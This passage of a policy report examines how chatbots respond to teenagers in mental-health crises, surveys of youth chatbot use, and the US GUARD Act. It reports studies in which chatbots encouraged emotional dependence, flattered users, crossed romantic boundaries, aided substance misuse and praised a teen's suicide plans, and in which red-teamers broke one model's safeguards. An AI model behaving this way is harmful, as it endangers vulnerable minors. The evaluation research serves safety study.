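The last layer alerts another person. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025 and said a small team would review flagged conversations before contacting parents. The alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about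 three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that.

Four alerts arrived on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour. Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depended more on an account's history than on the seriousness of a message. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but four alerts are too few to establish how the system works.

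Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings. The figure in the title makes the system look worse than it was, because only 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, and a parent would not need a separate alert for each message. It is more worrying that the new accounts triggered no alerts at all, at least for those that had been linked for long enough.

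Even with better detection, alerting a parent would not always help. One of the invented teenagers in the test had an abusive father and feared what he would do if he found out. A system that always contacts a parent could endanger such a child, but without any alerts, other parents would be unaware of an emergency.

### Early tests with single messages

In the best-known early study, led by the research organisation RAND and published in August 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide. Clinicians had rated how risky each question was to answer, and the researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times because its answers could vary. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, but their answers to intermediate-risk questions were inconsistent. The study tested isolated questions, so it could not show how the chatbots would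 respond after weeks of conversation.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT the same summer by posing as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. According to the 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, 44% of the replies contained harmful content. In its comments to FOX 29, OpenAI did not dispute the result and said that some conversations start out harmless and then move into sensitive territory.

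By November 2025, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI were responding better to explicit statements about suicide, which are the easiest to test. Its report *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) still rated chatbots an unacceptable risk for teenagers seeking such support, because they missed signs of other conditions.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University, is the most detailed test of how current models respond to teenagers. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about people aged 13 to 17. A language model then played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. At chosen points, the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting or declining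 an offer of help, to see how that choice changed the chatbot's behaviour.

The researchers ran the scenarios with and without an instruction that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put a teenager's safety first. Another model then graded the conversations against 22 safety criteria that the clinicians helped write. If a chatbot failed a criterion in any version of a scenario, the researchers counted the scenario as a failure on that criterion, so the rates below are higher than the chance of failure in a single conversation.

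| Type of failure | Without the teen instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing or mishandling indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding poorly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The instruction worked well where it prohibited something specific, such as romantic role-play. It made no difference to how the chatbot handled indirect signs of suicide risk, which a chatbot has to recognise on its own. A company that learns a user's age can therefore prevent some harms fairly easily, but telling the chatbot that Nora is 15 would not help it interpret her story.

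Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying. When the reasoning did not mention a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but did not include every step that the criteria required, 58% failed. When it included every step, 14% failed. In a small share of cases, the chatbot noted the risk in its reasoning but then skipped or postponed a required step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. A good counsellor would also respect a refusal, but would probably look for another way to keep the teenager safe.

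Pressure from the teenager made other failures more common. Without the teen instruction, failure rates on mental health diagnoses, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back after the chatbot had set a limit. Failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when the teenager declined outside help, but by only 1.6 points when the chatbot had the teen instruction. These figures do not establish that limits on information about suicide weaken in the same way.

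Nobody checked the simulated teenager against real teenagers, although clinicians found its messages realistic. The grading is also less certain than the precise percentages suggest. When the researchers compared the grader's judgments with those of clinicians, most were about whether a criterion applied. Only 58 were about the quality of a reply, and agreement on those was moderate. The researchers also tested the models through developer interfaces, so the results do not show how well parental alerts and other features of the finished apps would have worked.

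DistressBench points to a similar weakness. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 conversations, some with adults and some with minors, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and scores for minors and adults were nearly identical. Models seldom wrote anything harmful. But in 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service.

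In a sample of 200 of these incomplete replies, the researchers found that 94.5% of the conversations still offered some route to human help. The advice was usually too general or lacked a step. Such failures are less dramatic than the ones in the lawsuits but probably much more common.

### Do longer conversations make chatbots less safe?

Most of the evidence suggests that chatbots do worse in longer conversations, but few tests isolate the effect of length. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations, nearly all of which had three user messages. Rein and colleagues do not attribute the gap to length, because the longer cases may have been harder. They also tried to measure decline from one reply to the next, but gave up when clinicians could not agree on how to label the replies.

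They also published 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which testers tried to make one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, behave badly. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. The results show that a determined user can often break that model's safeguards, but not how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models with simulated children who kept asking follow-up questions. The answers often got worse as the conversation continued, even from models that had done well on single questions. Weaker models declined the most.

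Weilnhammer and colleagues tracked chatbot behaviour reply by reply in 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Nine chatbots talked with simulated users who had psychiatric vulnerabilities but were not specifically minors. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, steeply with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis and more gradually with depressed users. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so the increase may reflect growing pressure from them as well as the length of the conversations.

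The same researchers then replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning, and the difference lasted for at least five more exchanges. A bad reply therefore does some of its damage by influencing the replies that follow. A better answer when Nora rejected the hotline might have changed how the assistant treated her story.

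### Whether newer models do better

Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same companies, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found less concerning behaviour in the newer ones, except in xAI's Grok. Of the nine models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best and Grok 4 worst. All nine date from 2025 or earlier.

Among the more recent models in SAFE-Teen, failure rates without the teen instruction ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the instruction, they ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A child's risk may therefore depend heavily on which chatbot they use. Later versions do not always do better. In DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest score, 88.4%, while version 1.3 scored 84.9%. Longer replies tended to score higher in that test, which may explain part of version 1.2's lead.

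OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better in the company's own tests after an update in October 2025. The share of replies without disallowed content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for messages showing an intention to self-harm, and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. The company also reported more than 95% reliability in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. These tests deliberately use hard cases, so they do not measure the failure rate in everyday use.

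Seven months later, OpenAI was still working on safety in long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and can use them in a later chat, such as when a user mentions suicide in one conversation and asks a seemingly harmless question in another. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when danger emerged from context, and that it applied the company's rules for under-18s more consistently.

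The company reported in May that its changes had improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%, but did not give the rate before or after. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 60%, which would still leave four in ten test conversations without the intended response.

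## How many minors use chatbots and what is known about harm

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, and so have about half of children aged 9 to 12. Fewer use one for companionship or emotional support. Estimates range from one in eight to nearly three-quarters, mainly because researchers have asked different questions. The evidence on harm is weaker. Young people who confide in chatbots tend to be lonelier and more distressed than others, but most studies cannot show whether they felt this way before they started.

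### Who uses chatbots

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. The most common uses were finding information and getting help with schoolwork. Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, so some parents were unaware of it.

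For younger children, the fullest source is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, compared with 77% of those aged 16 and 17. A newer survey by the same organisation, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, including 36% of 9-year-olds. The lower figure probably does not mean that use fell, because the newer survey was about how children spend their free time, while the March survey also covered school. Both surveys found many users below 13, the minimum age for the most popular chatbots.

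### Companionship and emotional support

The most quoted figure in the debate is that 72% of teenagers have used AI companions. It comes from a survey Common Sense Media published in July 2025 and announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Later surveys with narrower questions, including McClain and colleagues' survey and one described in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), found much lower figures. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, found a fairly high figure when it asked students whether they used AI at difficult moments.

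| Survey | Who answered, and when | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | The same teenagers | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| RAND | 1,009 aged 12–21, November 2025 | Used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
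| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |
| The Jed Foundation | More than 5,500 middle and high school students, October 2025–April 2026 | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |

The 72% figure depends on a broad definition of AI companions. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that the survey defined them as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". This included both apps such as Character.AI and Replika and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Slides by Robb, who co-wrote the report, show that the survey's instructions excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions, but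 listed chatting about one's day or interests as examples of companion use. A teenager who had talked to ChatGPT once about football could reasonably have answered yes.

The 72% figure also covers anyone who had used an AI companion at least once, as the Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* explains. According to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 52% used companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. People often leave out these details when they repeat the figure. For example, *Internet-safety CEO warns parents on lack of AI guardrails* (2025), from the Christian news service AFN, cited CBN for the claim that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots "as companions" but did not define the term.

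Surveys that ask directly about companionship can produce very different results. In a February 2026 survey of adults, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 4% for companionship. Teenagers may differ from adults, but a question that counts ordinary conversation as using a "companion" will probably overstate how many teenagers treat a chatbot as a friend.

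RAND's figure of 19.2% comes from a survey that included people up to 21. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of seeking mental health advice from a chatbot were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14. The share among minors must therefore be below 19.2%, and many of the 8.2 million young people in RAND's national estimate are adults. Use is growing quickly, rising from 13.1% to 19.2% in about nine months. Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* dates the earlier RAND survey to February and March 2025.

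The Jed Foundation's question could include quite mild worries. In OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old from Texas described repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test. Under the foundation's question, he would count as someone who used AI when stressed. The students surveyed also came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in the foundation's programmes, and these may differ from other American schools.

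Fewer children regularly talk to chatbots about their feelings or problems than the higher figures suggest. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 13% of children who used AI, or about 11% of all children, did so at least weekly. Only 5% of all children said they would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person, but the figure was 16% among those who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten. A law aimed at emotional reliance would therefore concern a fairly small group of children, though unhappy children are more likely to be in it.

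### What OpenAI has disclosed

The best-known company figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* made the same calculation and also reported that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

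The 1.2 million includes adults and users around the world, so it does not show how many American minors were at risk. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. The figure leaves out people who only hint at suicide, and chatbots are also worse at recognising them. But because the cases being counted are so rare, mistaken flags can inflate the total. A detection system that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people.

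The figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because many people were already thinking about suicide when they opened the app. In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2023 school survey, about one in five high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. The users of any service that most teenagers use will include many of these students.

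The figure does show how often ChatGPT needs to respond well. If it gave a dangerous reply to just 1% of those 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people a week. A chatbot that scores very well on a safety test can therefore still give many dangerous replies, although these will not always lead to injury.

### The link with loneliness and distress

Several surveys have found that children who use AI more also feel worse. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The difference in happiness was smaller. Daily users rated their lives 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never used AI rated theirs 8.5.

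These comparisons cover all kinds of AI, including search summaries and homework tools, so they provide little evidence about companion chatbots. Teenagers are more likely than younger children to use AI every day. If teenagers are also lonelier, age could explain part of the difference.

The Jed Foundation found that students who turned to AI for emotional support, advice on problems or companionship had poorer mental health, were lonelier and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI was contributing to distress or distressed students were more likely to turn to AI. Some students may have had suicidal thoughts before they ever used a chatbot. The charity announced its full report under the headline *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026).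 The word "link" is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI use led to the suicidal thoughts.

Researchers call it a selection effect when people who choose to use something already differ from those who do not. McBain and colleagues found one in chatbot use. Young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of asking a chatbot for mental health advice. Higher rates of depression among chatbot users would therefore not show that chatbots cause depression, just as higher rates among physicians' patients do not show that physicians cause it.

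In an earlier survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, by The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those users, 65% said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Respondents whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times more likely to use it. Such young people would probably report worse mental health than their peers even if the chatbot had helped them.

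Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggested unhappy children might be seeking out AI that then makes their problems worse. If she is right, the children most likely to use chatbots for support also have the most to lose from bad advice.

### Studies over time and experiments

Researchers can try to separate these explanations by measuring the same people more than once. In *AI Technology Panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more mental health problems in the first survey tended to be more dependent on AI by the second, but earlier dependence on AI did not predict more mental health problems later. This result favours selection, but the study looked at AI technology in general, before companion chatbots became as capable and popular as they are now.

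Experiments can go further by randomly assigning people to different conditions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 981 adults different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. The assigned conditions made little difference overall, but people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The second finding does not establish harm, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use and so faced the same selection problem as the surveys. They also had no group that avoided chatbots.

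Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that short conversations with an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking with another person. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) followed 210 adults and found that those who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, had improved more after four weeks than those on a waiting list. Clinical researchers designed Therabot and monitored its conversations, so the result is stronger evidence for the benefits of carefully designed and monitored products than for those of a teenager's conversations with a general-purpose assistant. A few weeks is also too short to show whether a companion gradually replaces friends.

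In RAND's survey, 92% of young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND's researchers caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. Sixty-three per cent had told nobody they were using a chatbot this way, so many had no one to point out bad advice. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that short-term relief was common but did not always last, and that neutral or bad experiences were more common when AI replaced care instead of adding to it.

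Some users credit a chatbot with preventing a suicide. *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty said, unprompted, that it had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. These accounts have the same weakness as the families' allegations, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. They still matter for Congress, because a ban that prevented some deaths could also remove something that had helped other people.

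### Why the known deaths do not give a rate

The lawsuits do not provide the two figures needed to calculate a death rate, which are a reliable count of deaths caused by chatbots and a count of the people exposed to them. They include deaths in which a court may find that the chatbot played no part, and they leave out deaths in which the family never found the conversations or chose not to sue.

Some teenagers who use chatbots would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The CDC recorded just under 2,000 suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the total were the same today, and 64% of those teenagers had used chatbots, as in Pew's slightly younger sample, about 1,250 of the deaths each year would be among chatbot users. More than 200 would be among teenagers who had asked a chatbot for emotional support, and the number is probably higher because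 distressed teenagers are more likely to do so. Finding such conversations on a child's phone is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot caused the death.

National suicide figures cannot settle the question either. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots like it cannot explain that increase. The rate then fell in 2022, and many other things that affect young people have changed since. An annual total of about 2,000 deaths can also easily rise or fall by 50 by chance, so 20 deaths caused or prevented by chatbots would be undetectable.

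Better data would require comparing similar young people. With the family's consent, investigators could compare the chatbot records of every teenager who dies by suicide in a given area with those of living teenagers who had similar earlier problems. Researchers could also follow a large group of children from before they start using chatbots, using conversation records and not just the children's memories of their use.

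Companies could help most quickly. OpenAI could publish its weekly figure separately for minors, along with how it detects these conversations and how often ChatGPT's replies fall short. Companies could also give new safeguards to randomly chosen users first and measure whether those users fare better. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, so researchers with access to its records could compare heavy users just under 18 with those just over it, to see whether losing their companions left the younger group better off, worse off or using another chatbot.

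## The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18, requiring every company to do roughly what Character.AI did by choice in November 2025. It would also create criminal offences for companies whose chatbots draw minors into suicide, violence or sexual conduct, and make all chatbots state that they are not human. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on 28 October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026, by 22 votes to 0, according to Medill News Service.

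The committee replaced the whole October text with a version that Hawley had drafted, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The official print of the reported bill, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), is dated 11 May and contains both versions, with the old one crossed out. Several descriptions of the bill, including some that journalists wrote after the vote, match the old version.

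### What the committee changed

| Provision | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | Every chatbot | AI companions only |
| What makes a chatbot a companion | What its design encourages | How it behaves towards the user |
| Suicide and violence offence | Encouraging, promoting or coercing, with users of any age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
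| Sexual content offence | Posing a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct | Actually engaging minors in it or showing it to them |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The GUARD Act sets a maximum penalty of $250,000 for each criminal offence and for each civil violation of the rules on accounts, age checks, notices and minors' access. Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* gives this figure, but The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* and the education news site K-12 Dive incorrectly put the maximum at $100,000.

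K-12 Dive and Medill News Service also reported that users of all chatbots would have to verify their ages. The October version required this, but the version reported from committee requires age checks only for AI companions. The Record described this limit correctly but wrote that users would have to provide identity, biometric or financial data every time they talked to a companion. The bill requires companies to recheck accounts "periodically" and sets no interval.

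### How the bill defines chatbots and companions

The bill defines an AI chatbot as any online service or software that accepts open-ended input, adapts its output to that input and generates responses that nobody has fully written in advance. It excludes a program if its responses are "limited to contextualized replies", a phrase the bill does not define, and it cannot respond on a range of topics outside a narrow purpose.

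An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user" and meets either an emotional test or a character test. It meets the emotional test if it persistently responds in ways that suggest affection or attachment, or if it takes part in interactions where the user discloses emotions. It meets the character test if it has at least one lasting identity, persona or character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

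The October version defined an AI companion as a chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication or other emotional interaction. The reported version bases the definition on the chatbot's behaviour instead. A company could no longer defend itself by saying it had built a productivity tool, but an assistant could also count as a companion because of conversations its developer never intended.

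The word "sustained" clearly applies to a relationship, but it may or may not apply to an emotional interaction. Unless it applies to both, a single sad conversation might make an assistant a companion.

### How the ban would work

The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account, including those of adults, until the user proved they were 18 or over. New users would have to prove this when they opened an account. Companies could choose among several methods of checking age, such as identity documents and bank records, but asking for a date of birth would not be enough.

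If the age check shows that a user is a minor, the company must block access to the companion. The ban has no exceptions for parental consent, older teenagers or clinician-designed products. Because the duty to block depends on the result of the check, a company that ran a reasonable process would probably not break the ban if a 16-year-old passed by using a brother's driving licence.

The bill bans AI companions for minors, but companies could still offer them other products. Character.AI could keep its videos and stories, and OpenAI could offer teenagers a version of ChatGPT that did not behave like a companion. The bill leaves open whether a product with several modes counts as one chatbot or several. If ChatGPT counted as one chatbot and its emotional conversations made it a companion, adults who used it only for spreadsheets would also need an age check.

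A company that ignored these rules could face large penalties because each violation counts separately. The bill does not specify whether a violation means one child, one conversation or one day. If each child counts as one violation, a company that let 1,000 minors use a companion without any age check could owe up to $250 million.

### Suicide, violence and sexual content

The criminal offences would apply to all chatbots, including general-purpose assistants, whether or not these counted as companions. It would be a crime to make a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, injure themselves, kill someone or carry out imminent unlawful violence. A parallel offence covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct, describe or simulate it to them erotically, or give them erotic images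 of it. The bill sets fines for both offences but no prison term.

The committee narrowed the suicide offence to protect only minors. The October version would have covered adults too, and many of the people in the suits against OpenAI were adults. The reported version also drops "encourages" and "promotes", although encouragement is central to what many families allege.

Inducing someone usually means persuading them or causing them to act, which is hard to prove if they were already considering the act. In a case like Adam Raine's, a prosecutor could cite the chatbot's praise for his plans and its offer to help with a farewell letter. The company would answer that he had been suicidal for years. It would not be an offence in itself to give a minor information about suicide, advise him not to confide in his mother or fail to end the conversation, though a prosecutor might use any of these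 as evidence of inducement.

If the age checks worked, the ban would matter more than the Act's offences for children like Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer, who used Character.AI. Adam and Mathias Habib used ChatGPT, so the ban would have protected them only if ChatGPT counts as an AI companion under the Act.

*Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, describes the offences as covering companies that act "knowingly or recklessly". That condition could decide most prosecutions, but Senator Hawley's office left it out of its summary. The bill does not define reckless disregard. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is worse than being careless.

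It is unclear what the company must know. Any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes produce a terrible reply. If knowing that this happens occasionally is enough, every large developer risks prosecution. If the company must know about a particular conversation, convictions would be rare, because employees read very few conversations. A court would probably look for something in between, such as internal tests or complaints that revealed a recurring problem. That could discourage companies from testing their products thoroughly, although a company that deliberately avoided finding out might also be reckless.

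### The required notices

Every chatbot would have to tell users of any age, at the start of each conversation, that it is an AI system and not a human. It could not claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asked whether it was. It could not present itself, directly or indirectly, as a licensed therapist, doctor, lawyer, financial adviser or other professional.

Another notice, repeated at "reasonably regular intervals", would have to state that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a licensed professional for such advice. The committee removed the requirement to remind users every half hour that the chatbot is not human, so a teenager in a three-hour conversation would see repeated warnings about professional advice but might be told only once that the chatbot is a machine.

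The notices are easy to provide, but they may do little for the users the sponsors worry about most. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examined Reddit posts about AI companions that appeared to come from teenagers. It found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. One user knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it.

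The rule requiring a notice about professional services could also force a chatbot that clinicians built for therapy, like the one in the Therabot trial, to deny that it provides psychological services. Because its purpose is to discuss users' emotions, it would probably also count as a companion and be off limits to minors, unless it was limited enough to qualify as a narrow tool.

### Six products under the companion definition

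A role-play character app such as Character.AI is the clearest case of an AI companion. Its characters persist from one chat to the next, present themselves as fictional figures, and carry on friendships and romances with users. It is less clear that an app would count if it let a pupil interview an imitation Abraham Lincoln once for a history lesson, because the pupil would hardly have a sustained relationship with the character.

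**An AI search tool** would normally fall outside the ban because it answers questions without a persona and does not usually invite people to talk about their feelings. A 15-year-old could therefore use it without an age check. But it would still count as a chatbot because it takes open-ended questions on any subject, so it would have to show the notices, and its provider could be prosecuted under the criminal offences.

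A customer-service bot that can discuss only orders and returns probably qualifies as a narrow tool. A bot built on a general model that will chat about anything does not qualify, but apologising for a late parcel still does not make it a companion. The case is harder if a customer explains that the parcel was a present for her dying mother. She has disclosed an emotion and the bot may offer condolences, so whether it is a companion could depend on whether an emotional interaction must be "sustained".

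**A homework tutor** that covers only algebra may also be a narrow tool, and telling a pupil "good question" does not suggest affection. The tutor is more likely to count as a companion if it has a name, a cartoon face and a memory of the pupil's whole school year, which developers may add to keep children motivated. It would then present itself as a fictional character, and daily encouragement over several months could look like a sustained relationship. The developer could reduce the risk by removing the character, though some pupils might lose interest.

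A video-game character with scripted lines is not a chatbot. One that generates its own dialogue is clearly a fictional character, but it must also simulate a relationship to fall under the ban. A castle guard who gives directions does not, but a travelling companion who remembers the player and shows growing affection for her probably does. The narrow-tool exclusion might still apply if the character could talk only about the game. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots exempts some game characters and customer-service bots, but the GUARD Act names no exempt products.

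**A general-purpose assistant with memory** is the hardest case and affects the most children. Assistants such as ChatGPT do not usually present themselves as fictional characters, so the character test fits them poorly unless a user asks for role-play. The emotional test fits better. When a teenager repeatedly tells an assistant that she is lonely, and it responds warmly and remembers what she said, it is taking part in emotional disclosures in a way that resembles a relationship. Medill News Service reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, but the bill's text does not exempt general-purpose assistants.

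To keep its assistant out of the ban, a company could train it to avoid emotional conversations with minors. That might prevent the dependence that worries paediatricians. But if the assistant gave a distressed teenager a hotline number and changed the subject, that would be the kind of scripted response that clinicians criticise in current products. The bill does not protect a company whose assistant keeps talking to a suicidal teenager long enough to find out whether she is in danger.

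### The dispute over breadth

The best-known criticism of the bill comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF's *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026), published two days before the vote, argued that a student could lose access to algebra help, a teenager returning a product could be shut out of a customer-service chat, and even a search engine that used AI might need age checks. These concerns were reasonable for the October version, which required age checks for every chatbot and could treat ordinary friendliness as a sign of a companion, but they are much weaker against the reported bill. The Record nevertheless quoted the post in its article on the vote to approve the new bill.

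EFF revised its argument in May, in a post that Techdirt reprinted as *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026). EFF welcomed the narrower definition and accepted that it met some of the broadest objections. It still argued that a customer-service bot could fall under the ban if its replies were meant to sound empathetic. That is possible for a bot built on a general model, but the post does not address the exclusion for narrow tools, which would protect many other customer-service bots.

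The group's point about incentives is stronger. If one mistake could cost $250,000, a small developer unsure whether its tutor counts as a companion cannot wait for a court to decide. The safe choices are to check everyone's age, block children or remove the features that cause doubt. Children could therefore lose products that the ban does not cover. The bill lets state attorneys general seek court orders but not fines, so the risk of fines comes only from federal enforcement, though EFF wrote that state officials would enforce them too.

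*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, also responds to the amended bill. It describes the bill as a way to keep children off chatbots entirely, which the reported text does not support, but it correctly objects that parents have no say. The ban treats a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, even if the older one's parents believe that practising conversation with a chatbot helps. EFF understated the restriction on parents when it wrote that those who wanted their teenagers to use a companion would face "significant hurdles". The bill gives them no lawful way to authorise it.

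Hawley told the committee that the bill was "targeted" and "tailored". According to Duball, he called its approach to chatbots very modest, said that he and his co-sponsors could have gone much further, and stressed that companies could still offer children age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure. The sponsors' best answer to the early criticism is the amendment, which removed age checks from ordinary chatbots. Blumenthal warned colleagues that technology companies would send lobbyists to invoke the First Amendment and free enterprise. He may be right, but it is still unclear whether a tutor with a cartoon face counts as a companion. The US attorney general could resolve some of these doubts through regulations, but only by imposing requirements that the bill expressly authorises.

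Senator Ted Cruz voted for the bill but called for revisions immediately afterward, citing Alpha School in Texas, which he credited with extraordinary results from using AI with children. The reported text would probably not ban an ordinary teaching program. Congress could make this clearer by explicitly exempting educational tools, but it would then have to prevent companies from adding a few lessons to companion apps and marketing them as tutors.

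### What happened after Character.AI's ban

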